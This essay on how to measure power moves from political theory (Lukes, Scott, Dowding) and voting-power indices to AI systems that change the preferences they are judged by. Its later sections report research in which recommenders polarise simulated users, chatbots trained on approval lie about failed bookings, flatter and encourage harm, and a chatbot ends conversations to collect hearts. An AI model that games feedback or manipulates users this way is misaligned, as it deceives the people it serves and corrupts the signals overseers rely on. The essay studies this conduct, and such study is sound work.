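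Lukes replied in 2005 that these difficulties become less serious if researchers let their explanatory purpose determine what counts as a real interest, and justify that choice. He gave up the idea of a single correct list of real interests. As an example of usable evidence, he cited Martha Nussbaum's account of women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose members quickly stopped approving of traditions of deference that had once seemed good to them. Lukes finds this evidence compelling, provided that nobody else was pressuring the members. Letting purpose determine real interests is reasonable when explaining a particular case but awkward for measurement, because two researchers with different purposes could assign the same woman different real interests, and therefore different amounts of power, without either being mistaken.

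Benton also described what he called the *paradox of emancipation*. If domination has shaped people's wants, respecting those wants leaves them dominated, but if others act on their real interests instead, the people have not freed themselves. The blog Social Theory Applied quotes David West's charge that Lukes doesn't escape this paradox and seems to justify paternalistic interference. On West's own definition, A has power over B when A intrudes on B's autonomous formation of interests. An observer using this definition doesn't need to say what B's interests ought to have been, but still has to say what "autonomous" means.

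Lukes's best answer is that the power to shape what people want is never complete outside fiction. John Stuart Mill argued in 1869 that men had used the whole force of education to make women willing subjects, but he also pointed out that more and more women could see this. People who see part of what is happening to them can start to free themselves. It also matters how others respond to a finding that someone's preferences were shaped. If a study shows that the mayor's newsletter has changed Rosa's mind, a town might stop the newsletter and still hold whatever event she asks for.

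A different complaint is that Lukes doesn't explain how the shaping works. *Lukes on power*, a blog post on the second edition, calls this the central issue and finds very little about it in the book. The philosopher Jon Elster went further and denied that rulers could plausibly produce resignation on purpose. In his view, a process in people's own minds reduces their desires to what they can get, as when the fox decides that the grapes are sour. Lukes sees no reason why rulers couldn't encourage that process, and he doesn't think power has to be deliberate.

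A survey from India in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, shows how hard this is to settle from data. Only 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although women were considerably worse off in health and nutrition. The economist Amartya Sen took the widows' answers as a sign of quiet acceptance, but the figures don't show who or what taught the widows not to complain.

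### Consent in public, dissent in private

James Scott's *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) offers a different explanation of why the powerless seem to agree. Drawing mainly on slavery, serfdom, untouchability and colonial rule, Scott distinguished the "public transcript", what people say and do in front of the powerful, from the "hidden transcript", what they say among themselves. The book opens with an Ethiopian proverb about a wise peasant who bows deeply to the great lord and silently farts. Slaves and peasants told stories about bandit heroes and returning prophets, and they rebelled fairly often, although they almost always lost. Scott infers that they could imagine a different society and, if anything, were too hopeful about their chances.

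If Scott is right about a case, people have only misreported their preferences, which have not changed. A researcher who gains their trust can learn what they want by asking again in private, without having to estimate what they would have wanted if no one had shaped their preferences.

Lukes accepts much of this evidence but thinks Scott generalises too far from it. Scott's examples come mostly from openly brutal systems, where people had strong reasons to pretend and often had places to talk freely. Consent may be more common where the coercion is milder or harder to see. When there is no record of what people said in private, Scott tends to presume they were pretending, which is the point in dispute. Lukes adds that the same person can pretend about some things and believe others. Scott also allowed that Gaventa's study supports the idea of false consciousness.

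The dispute weakens some of Lukes's own evidence. If people leave a power relation as soon as they have the opportunity, it may have shaped their wants until its influence weakened, or they may have wanted to leave for years. The conversions in India and the Czech reactions in 1968 fit either explanation. To tell which is right, a researcher would need to know what people were saying in private before the opportunity arose.

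### Power or systematic luck?

Dowding doubts that Lukes's kind of power is present in many of the cases where people see it. Developing Barry's idea of luck, he argues that the structure of society makes some groups *systematically lucky*, so that they get what they want without acting. For example, governments that face elections have their own reasons to avoid a painful move to socialism, so capitalists rarely need to intervene. A group may also fail to get what it wants because its members find it hard to organise, even if no one stands in its way. Dowding uses the term "blame fallacy" for the assumption that wherever some people are powerless, others must be stopping them.

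Lukes and Haglund agree that researchers have to show that power is at work and may not infer it from who benefits, but they reject the word "luck" for advantages that recur. In their view, capitalists do constrain politicians simply by going about their normal business, because politicians' chances of re-election depend heavily on what investors do. The difficulty of organising may itself result from power, as in the United States, where the law does little to protect workers from being fired for forming a union. Lukes and Haglund use the repeal of the American estate tax as an example of misleading people about their own interests. Republicans often presented repeal as a way to help small farmers, although farms made up only a tiny percentage of the assets taxed and the very rich gained most.

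This disagreement is partly about words, and a dependence measure can settle some of it. If politicians protect profits because they expect owners to withdraw their money otherwise, then policy would change if the owners wanted something else, and the owners have power in the same way as the godfather. The owners are only lucky if politicians would protect profits whatever the owners wanted. The estate tax is harder because it depends on what the farmers would have wanted. Dowding accepts that false information can lead people to misjudge their own interests, so he and Lukes could agree to ask what farmers thought of the tax once they knew the figures.

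### What the third dimension asks of a measure

In 2005, Lukes said he had been mistaken to define power as affecting others in a way contrary to their interests. He now saw power as a capacity that its holder may never use and that can benefit the people subject to it, as a teacher's often does. His 1974 definition described domination, which is only one kind of power. He also conceded that he had written as if each person had a single set of interests. But some Christians refuse life-saving treatment because they believe accepting it would damn them, and it is hard to say whether their real interest lies in survival or in keeping their faith.

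Baldwin recommends Dahl's solution, which is to define power and interests separately. This would suit a measure of power, because a researcher could first ask how far Rosa's wants depend on the mayor and then ask whether the change was bad for her. People who disagree about the second question might still agree about the first.

Even with interests set aside, measuring power as Lukes conceives it requires a *baseline preference* to use in place of the person's current one, which none of the three kinds of preference-tracking measure contains. For Lukes, the baseline is what the person would want without the power relation, but he gives no general rule for finding it. In rational persuasion, for instance, A causes B to think differently, but B accepts A's reasons freely. Lukes couldn't reconcile these two descriptions, so he couldn't decide whether rational persuasion is a form of power.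 It therefore remains unclear whether the baseline should keep or remove what Rosa learned from a friend who told her the truth about the traders.

It is also unclear how many influences to remove. Suppose the mayor's newsletter and the local paper both push Rosa towards markets, and either alone would have been enough to persuade her. Removing only the newsletter changes nothing, so the comparison shows no influence. Lukes would say that both exercised power over her, but he set aside the problem of how to detect such cases. Removing both would reveal the influence, but the same reasoning might then apply to her schooling and her family. Alan Bradshaw, an early critic, warned in 1976 that this kind of thought experiment leads towards a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena". If Rosa had grown up there, she might have no opinion about markets or concerts.

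## Why would an AI system change the preferences it is judged by?

The mayor of Rosa's town likes markets and so has a motive to shape what Rosa wants. Suppose the town instead puts software in charge of the square and rewards it according to Rosa's satisfaction score. The software has no preference of its own for markets or concerts. But the score rises when Rosa wants whatever is easiest to provide, so changing what she wants is one way to raise the score.

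Many real AI systems have targets of this kind. Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees next, often learn from clicks and likes, and some companies train chatbots partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

### A five-round illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A streaming service shows a user one item per round and scores a point whenever the user enjoys it. It can satisfy the user's present taste 60% of the time. It could instead show different content for two rounds, which the user would enjoy only 20% of the time, but which would create a new taste that the service can satisfy 90% of the time. Over *T* rounds, the expected scores are:

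- serving the present taste: 0.6*T*
- changing the taste first: 0.4 + 0.9(*T* − 2)

| Rounds | Serve the present taste | Change the taste first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 18.0 | 25.6 |

Changing the taste gives a higher total score when the *horizon*, the number of future rounds that count, is at least five. Nobody at the service has to intend manipulation, or even notice it. An algorithm that tries out sequences of items and repeats the ones that score best could arrive at the second plan by itself. It needs only a preference it can influence and a horizon long enough to make up for the two bad rounds.

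The second plan scores higher on a satisfaction measure because the user ends up enjoying 90% of what they see. With their original tastes, they would enjoy only 20% of it. We can't tell from these scores whether the service manipulated the user or helped them discover a new interest, such as jazz.

### Which variables a system has reason to influence

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a general test for such cases. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal diagrams with special nodes for an agent's decision and its score, or "utility". In their example, a recommender decides which posts to show, the posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks that make up the score.

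A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable when influencing that variable is a way to change its expected score. Formally, there is such an incentive over *X* if, for every optimal policy,

*E*[*U*(*X_d*)] ≠ *E*[*U*],

given what the system observes when it decides. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *U* is the total score. *U*(*X_d*) is the score if *X* took the value it would have had under some decision *d*, while everything else still followed from the decision the system really made.

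The streaming service passes this test. If we treat the choice between its two plans as a single decision and let *T* be 10, the better plan, which changes the user's taste, scores 7.6. If the service showed the same content but the user's taste stayed as it would have been under the other plan, the user would enjoy 20% of the ten items, for a score of 2. The difference of 5.6 comes entirely from the change in taste.

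Everitt and colleagues also prove that a diagram allows such an incentive over *X* if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the score. In their example, such a path runs through the user's influenced opinions but not through the opinions the user held beforehand, which the system can't change. The path doesn't show the incentive's strength or direction. For example, the streaming service has the same path at four rounds, even though changing the taste would then lower its score.

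The definition excludes side effects by design. A system may change people's opinions in ways that don't affect its score, so removing the incentive to change them doesn't guarantee that they stay the same.

### A recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether an algorithm would act on such an incentive. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They use *user tampering* to mean a recommender influencing users' opinions as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement. They call tampering "learnable" when the system has an incentive to tamper. The system "exploits" tampering when, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make from the same training if recommendations had no effect on users'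 later preferences.

In one simulation, a recommender offers each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns a point per click and sees the clicks but not the user's leanings. One of the five simulated users, labelled "strong left", at first clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever left-wing or right-wing users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

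The trained recommender typically spent the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user inferring what the user liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan. It then showed mainly left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom opposing articles didn't polarise, it mostly recommended centrist articles. It used the same strategy on left-wing and right-wing users who weren't part of its training.

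Changing a user's preferences can increase clicks. The strong-left user would click on about 12 of 30 articles if all were left-wing. At the 75% limit, the same user would click on about 11 of the last 15 alone.

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, drawing loosely on studies of social media, so the result shows what an algorithm may do with influence over users, but not how much influence real recommenders have. A much simpler policy earned a similar reward by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the most-clicked source. They find it worrying that training kept producing the tampering policy when an alternative did about as well. But ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, so the simple policy probably benefited from some polarisation too.

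Engagement is still a training target. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model, built from the logs of 2.5 million users, that predicts whether a user will like, share or dislike the next item. Developers could use such a model to train a recommender on simulated users. This training would reward the recommender for changing people's tastes only if the model had learned how earlier items affect later reactions.

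### Chatbots trained on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test on language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each cycle, the chatbot talked with other language models, which played users and gave feedback on its replies. Training then made the best-rated kinds of reply more likely and the worst-rated less likely. The conversations lasted one or two turns and covered therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions.

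Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because the simulated users couldn't see the error and disliked being told about it. In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training.

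Most of this behavior games people's feedback without changing what they want. A lie about a booking changes what the user believes about the outcome, and agreeing with someone's politics may leave their views as they were. The advice setting comes closer to changing preferences. Its users were undecided about choices such as trying cigarettes, and the chatbot made them more likely to try them by leaving out the drawbacks.

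The clearest case is in the booking setting, where the chatbot sometimes asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who no longer wants a ticket won't mind going without one. Elster's fox talked himself out of wanting the grapes, whereas here the chatbot tries to change what someone else wants. When Williams and colleagues filtered out training conversations that another model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage them instead.

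Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour. Two companies have since reported the results of training chatbots on feedback from real people.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but a small user trial suggested that people liked it, so the company released it.

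At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict when users would react to a reply with a heart, and used its predictions as one of three rewards for a chatbot, along with helpfulness and safety. They tested each version on at least a million real prompts. Giving the heart reward a small weight increased hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%, though still only about 0.13% of replies got one.

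The chatbot became more cheerful. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of replies with the higher weight, up from 0.72%, sometimes when the user didn't want to stop. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot had learned to end conversations.

Both cases confirm that training on approval can distort a chatbot's behaviour outside simulations, but neither shows that users' preferences changed. The people who gave Meta's chatbot more hearts may have had the same preferences as before.

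*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, for their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common category, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer, with honesty and harmlessness among its aims, also did not reliably give such replies lower scores. Training on these ratings could therefore encourage such replies. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others, in which case some users are getting what they want.

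*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of a further step, "preference laundering", in which, after long interaction, a system's own objectives become part of what its users want. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to observe this.

### Matching an intention while shaping it

A common proposal for making AI safe is to build systems that do what people intend. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that aligning AI with human preferences is futile if developers ignore AI's power to change those preferences. They point out that behaviour and preferences affect each other. A recommender designed only to change what people click on may therefore also change what they like.

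Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, describe an intent-aligned system as one that picks the action it expects a person to rate most highly, given that person's intention. They argue that because the system can also influence the intention, it will tend to steer people towards simpler goals that are easier to satisfy. They think this would happen even if the system were truthful, understood people's values perfectly and sought no power for itself.

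In their main simulation, Mitelut and colleagues give a person four options with the same average reward. The value the person places on each option drifts at random, and over 10,000 choices the person usually keeps choosing all four. The researchers then add an AI system that recommends the option it judges most valuable to the person and slightly raises the value the person places on it. Each increase is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet the person ends up choosing one option almost all the time.

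Such a small nudge can matter because nudges in the same direction add up, while random pushes partly cancel out. The sum of 10,000 random pushes of size 1 is typically about 100, and 10,000 nudges of size 1/200 in the same direction add up to 50. As the favoured option gains value, the system also becomes more likely to recommend it again.

This is a good demonstration that weak but consistent influence can narrow what people choose. It doesn't show that intent-aligned systems *learn* to exert such influence, because Mitelut and colleagues built the nudge into the simulation instead of having the AI system discover that changing the person's values would raise its score. They also tried a system that saw only the person's initial values and never updated them, and choices still narrowed, though less. That system had nothing to gain from changing the person's values, so the narrowing was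 a side effect.

The argument by Mitelut and colleagues also depends on which intention the system has to match. If the streaming service has to satisfy whatever taste the user has in each round, changing the taste gives a higher total score from five rounds on. If it has to satisfy the taste the user had at the start, the new content scores 0.2 in every round, and changing the taste never gives a higher total. They are right that a system can match people's current intentions while shaping them, but it doesn't follow that every intent-aligned system will.

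### What weakens the incentive

A short horizon removes the reward for slow changes. Suppose the streaming service runs indefinitely, but each round counts for only a fraction γ as much as the one before. Changing the taste then increases the total reward only if 0.2 + 0.7γ² is greater than 0.6, which means γ must be above about 0.76. Kasirzadeh and Evans set γ to 0.999, so a click at the end of a session counted almost as much as one at the start.

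But short horizons do little to prevent tricks that work quickly. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained lied and flattered in conversations of one or two turns, and Meta's chatbot gained hearts by saying goodbye. Soon after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users come to regret. But it could also reward changing what satisfies them, as in the streaming example, where the second plan is worthwhile only over a longer horizon.

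A system also has to find the strategy that increases its reward. The streaming service's second plan at first lowers enjoyment from 60% to 20%, so an algorithm that tested one new item at a time might abandon it. Lying about a booking is rewarded immediately, which makes it much easier to learn. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

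Rewards for things other than approval can reduce the incentive, if they carry enough weight. In Meta's experiment, the higher weight on hearts cut the helpfulness score by 16%, compared with 4% for the lower one, and Han and colleagues treat the tricks that the higher weight produced as a limit on how much weight to give hearts. OpenAI's main reward signal had restrained flattery until the update weakened that signal. Williams and colleagues found that adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data was less effective, even when the examples made up to 75% of the data.

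Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts the *original* user would make, so it would gain nothing by changing that user's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. If someone becomes interested in politics for their own reasons, the recommender would still treat them as uninterested.

Users can also resist by using the service less. In the mathematical model of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), recommendations can pull a user's opinion part of the way toward the view they are shown, but the opinion drifts back to the original if the user gradually cuts down on the service. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds conditions under which users are better off cutting down, even though they see less content. This helps people who notice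 the change and dislike it, but the streaming user, who now enjoys 90% of what they see, has little reason to cut down.

Developers could limit the influence directly. When Mitelut and colleagues set a hard limit on how far their system could move the value of any option, the person kept using more of the options. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total over time. Both caps compare the person's preferences with those they would have developed under a baseline policy. Nobody can observe those baseline preferences, so developers would have to estimate them to enforce the caps. Carroll and colleagues have tried to make such estimates for recommender systems.

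## Does it help to vary preferences by hypothesis?

It is hard to estimate what a person would have wanted without someone's influence. Some researchers avoid the problem by ignoring what the person wants now and working out what would happen under each preference the person might have, as in a dependence measure. Voting theorists have used versions of this method for decades.

### Power from the rules alone

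A traditional voting-power index uses the rules of a vote and ignores who wants what. The Penrose–Banzhaf index, named after Lionel Penrose (1946) and John Banzhaf (1965), is one of the two best known. To calculate a voter's score, list every way the other voters could vote and count the cases in which this voter's ballot would decide the result. With *n* voters there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such cases, so the score is

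*β* = (cases in which the voter is decisive) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats in a parliament, and a motion needs 51 votes. Any two parties can pass it together, so each party is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four ways those two can vote. All three parties score ½, including the one with two seats.

The score is also the probability of casting a decisive vote if everyone votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no. Bovens and Beisbart (2007) point out that these assumptions don't always describe real voters. Felsenthal and Machover reply to this kind of criticism by distinguishing *a priori* voting power, which depends only on the decision rule, from actual voting power. They think actual power depends on too many things, such as diplomacy and the members' interests, to be measured in practice.

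A priori power is reasonable to measure when designing a constitution, since nobody knows what future members will want. But it can't reveal preference-shaping. If one party leader persuaded every other member of parliament to agree with her on everything, all the scores would stay the same.

### Small changes of mind

Napel and Widgrén accept a priori indices for some purposes, such as deciding which voting weights in the EU Council of Ministers would be fair. To explain particular decisions, they want to take preferences into account. In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, they do so by asking how far the outcome would move if one player's preference moved slightly.

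In one of their examples, three voters choose a policy between 0 and 1 by majority. Each voter has a favourite point, and the middle one wins. Suppose voters 2 and 3 favour 0.3 and 0.7. If voter 1 favours 0.5, the outcome is 0.5, and if voter 1's favourite shifted to 0.51, the outcome would too. The outcome moves exactly as far as the preference, so voter 1's power is 1. If voter 1 favours 0.2 instead, the outcome is 0.3 and a small change in voter 1's preference has no effect, so voter 1's power is 0.

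Averaging over the preferences that players might have gives a more general score. In another example, an agenda setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to five voters and needs four to accept. When everyone's favourite policy is drawn at random, the agenda setter scores 0.625 and each voter scores 0.15. A count of decisive ballots would leave out the agenda setter, who doesn't vote.

Someone who often likes the outcome but can't affect it, like the resident who agreed with the council but had no vote, scores 0.

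### Can an ability depend on preferences?

Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, argue that basing a power index on preferences is a mistake. They think power is the ability to affect an outcome, so a measure of it must leave out whether the person wants to do so. In their main example, Robinson Crusoe has a laptop on which he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He can't stand Wagner, but he is still able to watch the opera. Likewise, salt that never touches water is still soluble, and the US Congress has the power to override vetoes even if the president never vetoes a bill.

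Braham and Holler object to verdicts like the one Napel and Widgrén reached about a three-player game. Player *a* needs either *b* or *c* to form a majority, and offers one of them a tiny share of the gains. A rational player accepts, because refusing brings nothing. Napel and Widgrén concluded that *b* and *c* have more or less no power, although their Penrose–Banzhaf scores are ¼ each, against ¾ for *a*. Braham and Holler answer that *b* could still refuse, however foolish that would be.

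In their 2005 reply, Napel and Widgrén argued that what a person can bring about depends on what others want and on how they respond to what that person wants. One of their examples is Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya. What he could buy with his oil money depended partly on what other governments thought he meant to do with imported chemicals.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Braham and Holler exclude the preferences of the person whose power they are measuring and set aside everyone else's. Napel and Widgrén's best examples are mostly about other people's preferences. It seems right both that Crusoe doesn't lose an ability by disliking Wagner and that Gaddafi's options depended on other governments.

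They disagree more sharply about wants that a person is unable to have. Braham and Holler accept that a true phobia removes an option, because someone who could not do something under any circumstances isn't free to choose it, but they hold that a mere dislike does not. Napel and Widgrén object that strong dislike shades gradually into phobia. Someone may avoid lifts because of claustrophobia or because they are keen on exercise, with many degrees in between.

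Braham and Holler's test for a loss of power is roughly Carter's test for a loss of freedom, so on their view a newsletter doesn't reduce Rosa's power unless it makes her psychologically incapable of choosing a concert. A shaper who stops just short of that point gets nearly the same result without changing Rosa's power score.

### Recording the menu

In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) offer a way to settle much of the dispute. They hold everyone else's preferences at their actual values and vary only the person's own. The person's *menu* is the set of outcomes he or she could bring about in this way.

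Formally, let *φ* be the rule that turns everyone's reported preferences into an outcome. Let *Rᵢ* be the preference that person *i* reports, *R₋ᵢ* the preferences that everyone else reports, and *Tᵢ* the set of preferences that *i* might have. The menu is then

*Mᵢ*(*R₋ᵢ*) = { *φ*(*Rᵢ*, *R₋ᵢ*) : *Rᵢ* ∈ *Tᵢ* }.

In a yes-or-no vote, a decisive voter has the menu {Yes, No}. Any other voter's menu contains only the result that will happen anyway. In the unanimous committee that bought a building, each member's menu is just {Yes}.

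The menu describes an ability, as Braham and Holler require, because its definition doesn't include the person's current preference. It does depend on other people's preferences, so it describes what the person can achieve among these particular people. A researcher who doesn't know what the others want can average the menu's size over the preferences they might have. In a yes-or-no vote, this average is 1 plus the probability that the voter is decisive, so the Penrose–Banzhaf index is a special case.

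Basteck and Lojkine apply the method only to *strategy-proof* rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting a preference. This restriction lets them treat what people report as what they want, but excludes most bargaining.

Menus can also describe power over other people. Suppose three people take turns choosing from objects *a*, *b* and *c*. The first can have any of the three, the second can have either of the remaining two, and the third has no choice. If the second person likes *a* best and *b* next, the first person's choice also determines whether the second gets *a* or *b*. Basteck and Lojkine call influence over your own object *freedom*, and influence over someone else's object *power over others*. Both concern what people get, so neither includes the power to change which object someone wants.

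Having a larger menu is not the same as being satisfied, but the two are related. Under a strategy-proof rule, you always get your favourite item from your menu. A rule that gives you a larger menu, whatever the others want, therefore can't leave you worse off. Basteck and Lojkine prove that the converse also holds if every outcome that matters to you could be your favourite. They also show that if your preferences are random and independent of other people's, with every ranking equally likely, then

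average menu size = number of outcomes × probability of getting your favourite.

### Which preferences might a person have?

The menu depends on *Tᵢ*, the list of preferences the person might have, and somebody has to draw up that list. Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, take theirs from the other players. They replace one player's preferences with those of each other player in turn and see how much the outcome changes. The player's power is the average of

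(*a* − *b*) / (*c* − *d*),

where each letter stands for how good an outcome is by the player's real preferences. The outcome is the actual one for *a*, and for *b* it is what would happen if this player had the other player's preferences. For *c*, everyone shares this player's preferences, and for *d*, everyone shares the other player's. The fraction therefore compares the player's influence with that of someone who controls everything the group controls.

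They illustrate the advantage over small changes with two players who are choosing a number. Player 1 wants 1, player 2 wants 2, and the number will be 2.5 if they don't agree. Player 1 makes one offer. Player 2 will accept anything from 1.5 to 2.5, so player 1 offers 1.5. A slight change in what player 1 wants wouldn't alter this offer, so Napel and Widgrén's measure gives player 1 no power. But if player 1 wanted 2, the offer would be 2. If we score each outcome by its distance from player 1's favourite, with a minus sign, the formula gives

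(−0.5 − (−1)) / (0 − (−1)) = 0.5.

Borrowing other people's preferences keeps the calculation manageable. Görlach and Motz note that Lojkine's earlier proposal, which considered every possible preference, would often be impossible to carry out. Basteck and Lojkine reply that other players' preferences are a suitable list only in some situations. Crusoe, alone on his island, has nobody's preferences to borrow, so the formula can't describe his power to choose between a book and an opera, though the menu can.

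The formula is also undefined when everyone has the same preferences, because there are no different preferences to substitute. Görlach and Motz exclude such cases by assuming a conflict of interest, which is natural in a theory of bargaining. (For unanimous votes, they suggest instead assigning a voter a power of 1 if that voter's ballot could change the result and 0 if it couldn't.) But a successful shaper may remove the conflict of interest, and the test has fewer different preferences to use as the shaper wins more people over.

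A researcher who uses menus has to decide whether to list preferences that the person no longer has. Suppose the newsletter works so well that Rosa always wants a market. If her list contains only that preference, her menu is {market}, even though the town office would hold a concert if she asked. If the list also includes a preference for a concert, her menu is {market, concert}, the same as before the newsletter. Basteck and Lojkine's main results assume a list on which each outcome that matters to a person comes first under at least one preference, which would give Rosa the larger menu. That menu correctly describes what the town office would do, but the assumption guarantees that no newsletter can shrink it. The same choice arises for AI objectives that average over values drawn from a fixed distribution.

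### Three voters and a persuader

An invented example shows what this approach gets right and what it misses. Three voters decide a series of motions by majority. Voters 1 and 3 each favor a motion half the time, independently of each other. Voter 3 has brought voter 2 to agree with voter 3 on everything.

By the rules alone, each voter is decisive half the time. To find the menus, we hold the other two voters' preferences at their actual values:

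- Voter 1 faces two people who always agree, so voter 1 is never decisive.
- Voter 2 faces voters 1 and 3, who disagree half the time, so voter 2 is decisive half the time.
- Voter 3 faces voters 1 and 2. They also disagree half the time, because voter 2 wants whatever voter 3 wants, so voter 3 is decisive half the time.

The result for voter 3 is odd because it ignores that voter 2 would have changed sides too. For their opinion leader, Beisbart and Bovens avoided this problem by letting the follower's vote change with the leader's. If voter 2's preference follows voter 3's in the same way, voter 3 decides every motion.

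| | Gets what they want | Decisive by the rules alone | Decisive with others held fixed | Decisive if voter 2 follows voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Voter 3 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Before voter 3 persuaded anyone, all three voted independently and each got what they wanted three-quarters of the time. Persuasion has raised voter 2's satisfaction to 100% without changing voter 2's power score. This is the main advantage of varying a person's own preference by hypothesis, since voter 2 would have counted as a winner on a satisfaction measure. Basteck and Lojkine's equation linking menus to satisfaction would still predict 75%, because voter 2's average menu size is still 1.5. The equation fails here because voter 2's preferences are no longer independent of voter 3's.

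But with others' preferences held fixed, voter 3's score is also the same as before. The persuasion changes only voter 1's score, which falls from ½ to 0. A researcher looking at these scores would see that voter 1 had lost power, but not that anyone had gained it.

The problem gets worse if voter 3 persuades voter 1 too. All three then agree on every motion, so with the others' votes held fixed, nobody is ever decisive. Voter 3's score drops from ½ to 0 just as voter 3 gains complete control. Beisbart (2007), in *Measuring Influence under Probability Models with Dependent Votes*, discusses a general form of this objection, which Machover had raised. The objection is that when the positive correlation between votes is strong enough, no voter is ever critical, so the probability of being critical is a poor measure of influence.

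One response is to stop measuring power by decisiveness. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) argues that a ballot can help cause a result that would have happened without it, and proposes a measure that gives such ballots partial credit. This avoids the conclusion that nobody influenced a unanimous vote. But all three ballots contribute equally to the unanimous result, so crediting them doesn't show that voter 3 shaped how the other two voted.

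Basteck and Lojkine hope to extend their method to cases in which other people adapt their strategies when one person's preferences change. That would capture a good deal of bargaining, but not voter 3's influence, because voter 2 always votes sincerely on a preference that came from voter 3, rather than adapting a strategy.

To credit voter 3, a researcher has to model how one person's preference affects another's. Rusinowska and de Swart, in *On some properties of the Hoede-Bakker index*, study an index that includes such a model. Each player starts with an inclination towards yes or no, and the players influence one another before the group decides. If we vary the voters' inclinations instead of their final preferences, changing voter 3's always changes the result and changing voter 2's never does, because voter 3 persuades voter 2 before the vote. The index covers every combination of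 inclinations, so the researcher doesn't need to know what voter 2 originally wanted. But the researcher does need to know who influences whom, which the voting record alone won't show.

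## What happens when an AI maximises power averaged over possible values?

Voting theorists calculate power to describe a set of rules or to choose between several. Some AI researchers propose giving an AI system a similar calculation as its goal, so that it tries to increase the power of the people it serves. Since the calculation doesn't depend on what those people want now, the system should gain nothing by changing what they want.

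Mistakes in the formula matter more here than in voting theory, because a capable system may raise its score in ways its designers never thought of.

### Values, actions and a domain

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a measure of this kind in 2024. He wanted to define *corrigibility*, which is roughly an AI's readiness to let a particular person, its *principal*, correct it, redirect it or switch it off, and to help them do so. He thought a corrigible AI should give its principal power, meaning that the principal's values should shape some part of the world through the principal's own actions.

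His causal diagram has four parts:

- *Environment*: everything that influences the person's values, from genes to brainwashing, including what the AI does
- *Values*: a function that gives each possible outcome a number, on the same limited scale for everyone
- *Actions*: what the person deliberately does
- *Domain*: the part of the world under study, such as the person's diet

Arrows run from the environment to values, actions and the domain, from values to actions, and from actions to the domain. Another arrow runs directly from values to the domain, to cover the ways people unintentionally reveal what they want, such as body language. Harms assumes that no environment rules out any set of values, so we can always ask what would happen if the person had different ones.

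The calculation begins with one environment, *x*, and one set of values, *v*. We then draw another set of values, *v′*, at random from a fixed distribution called *Q*. The person's *local power* is

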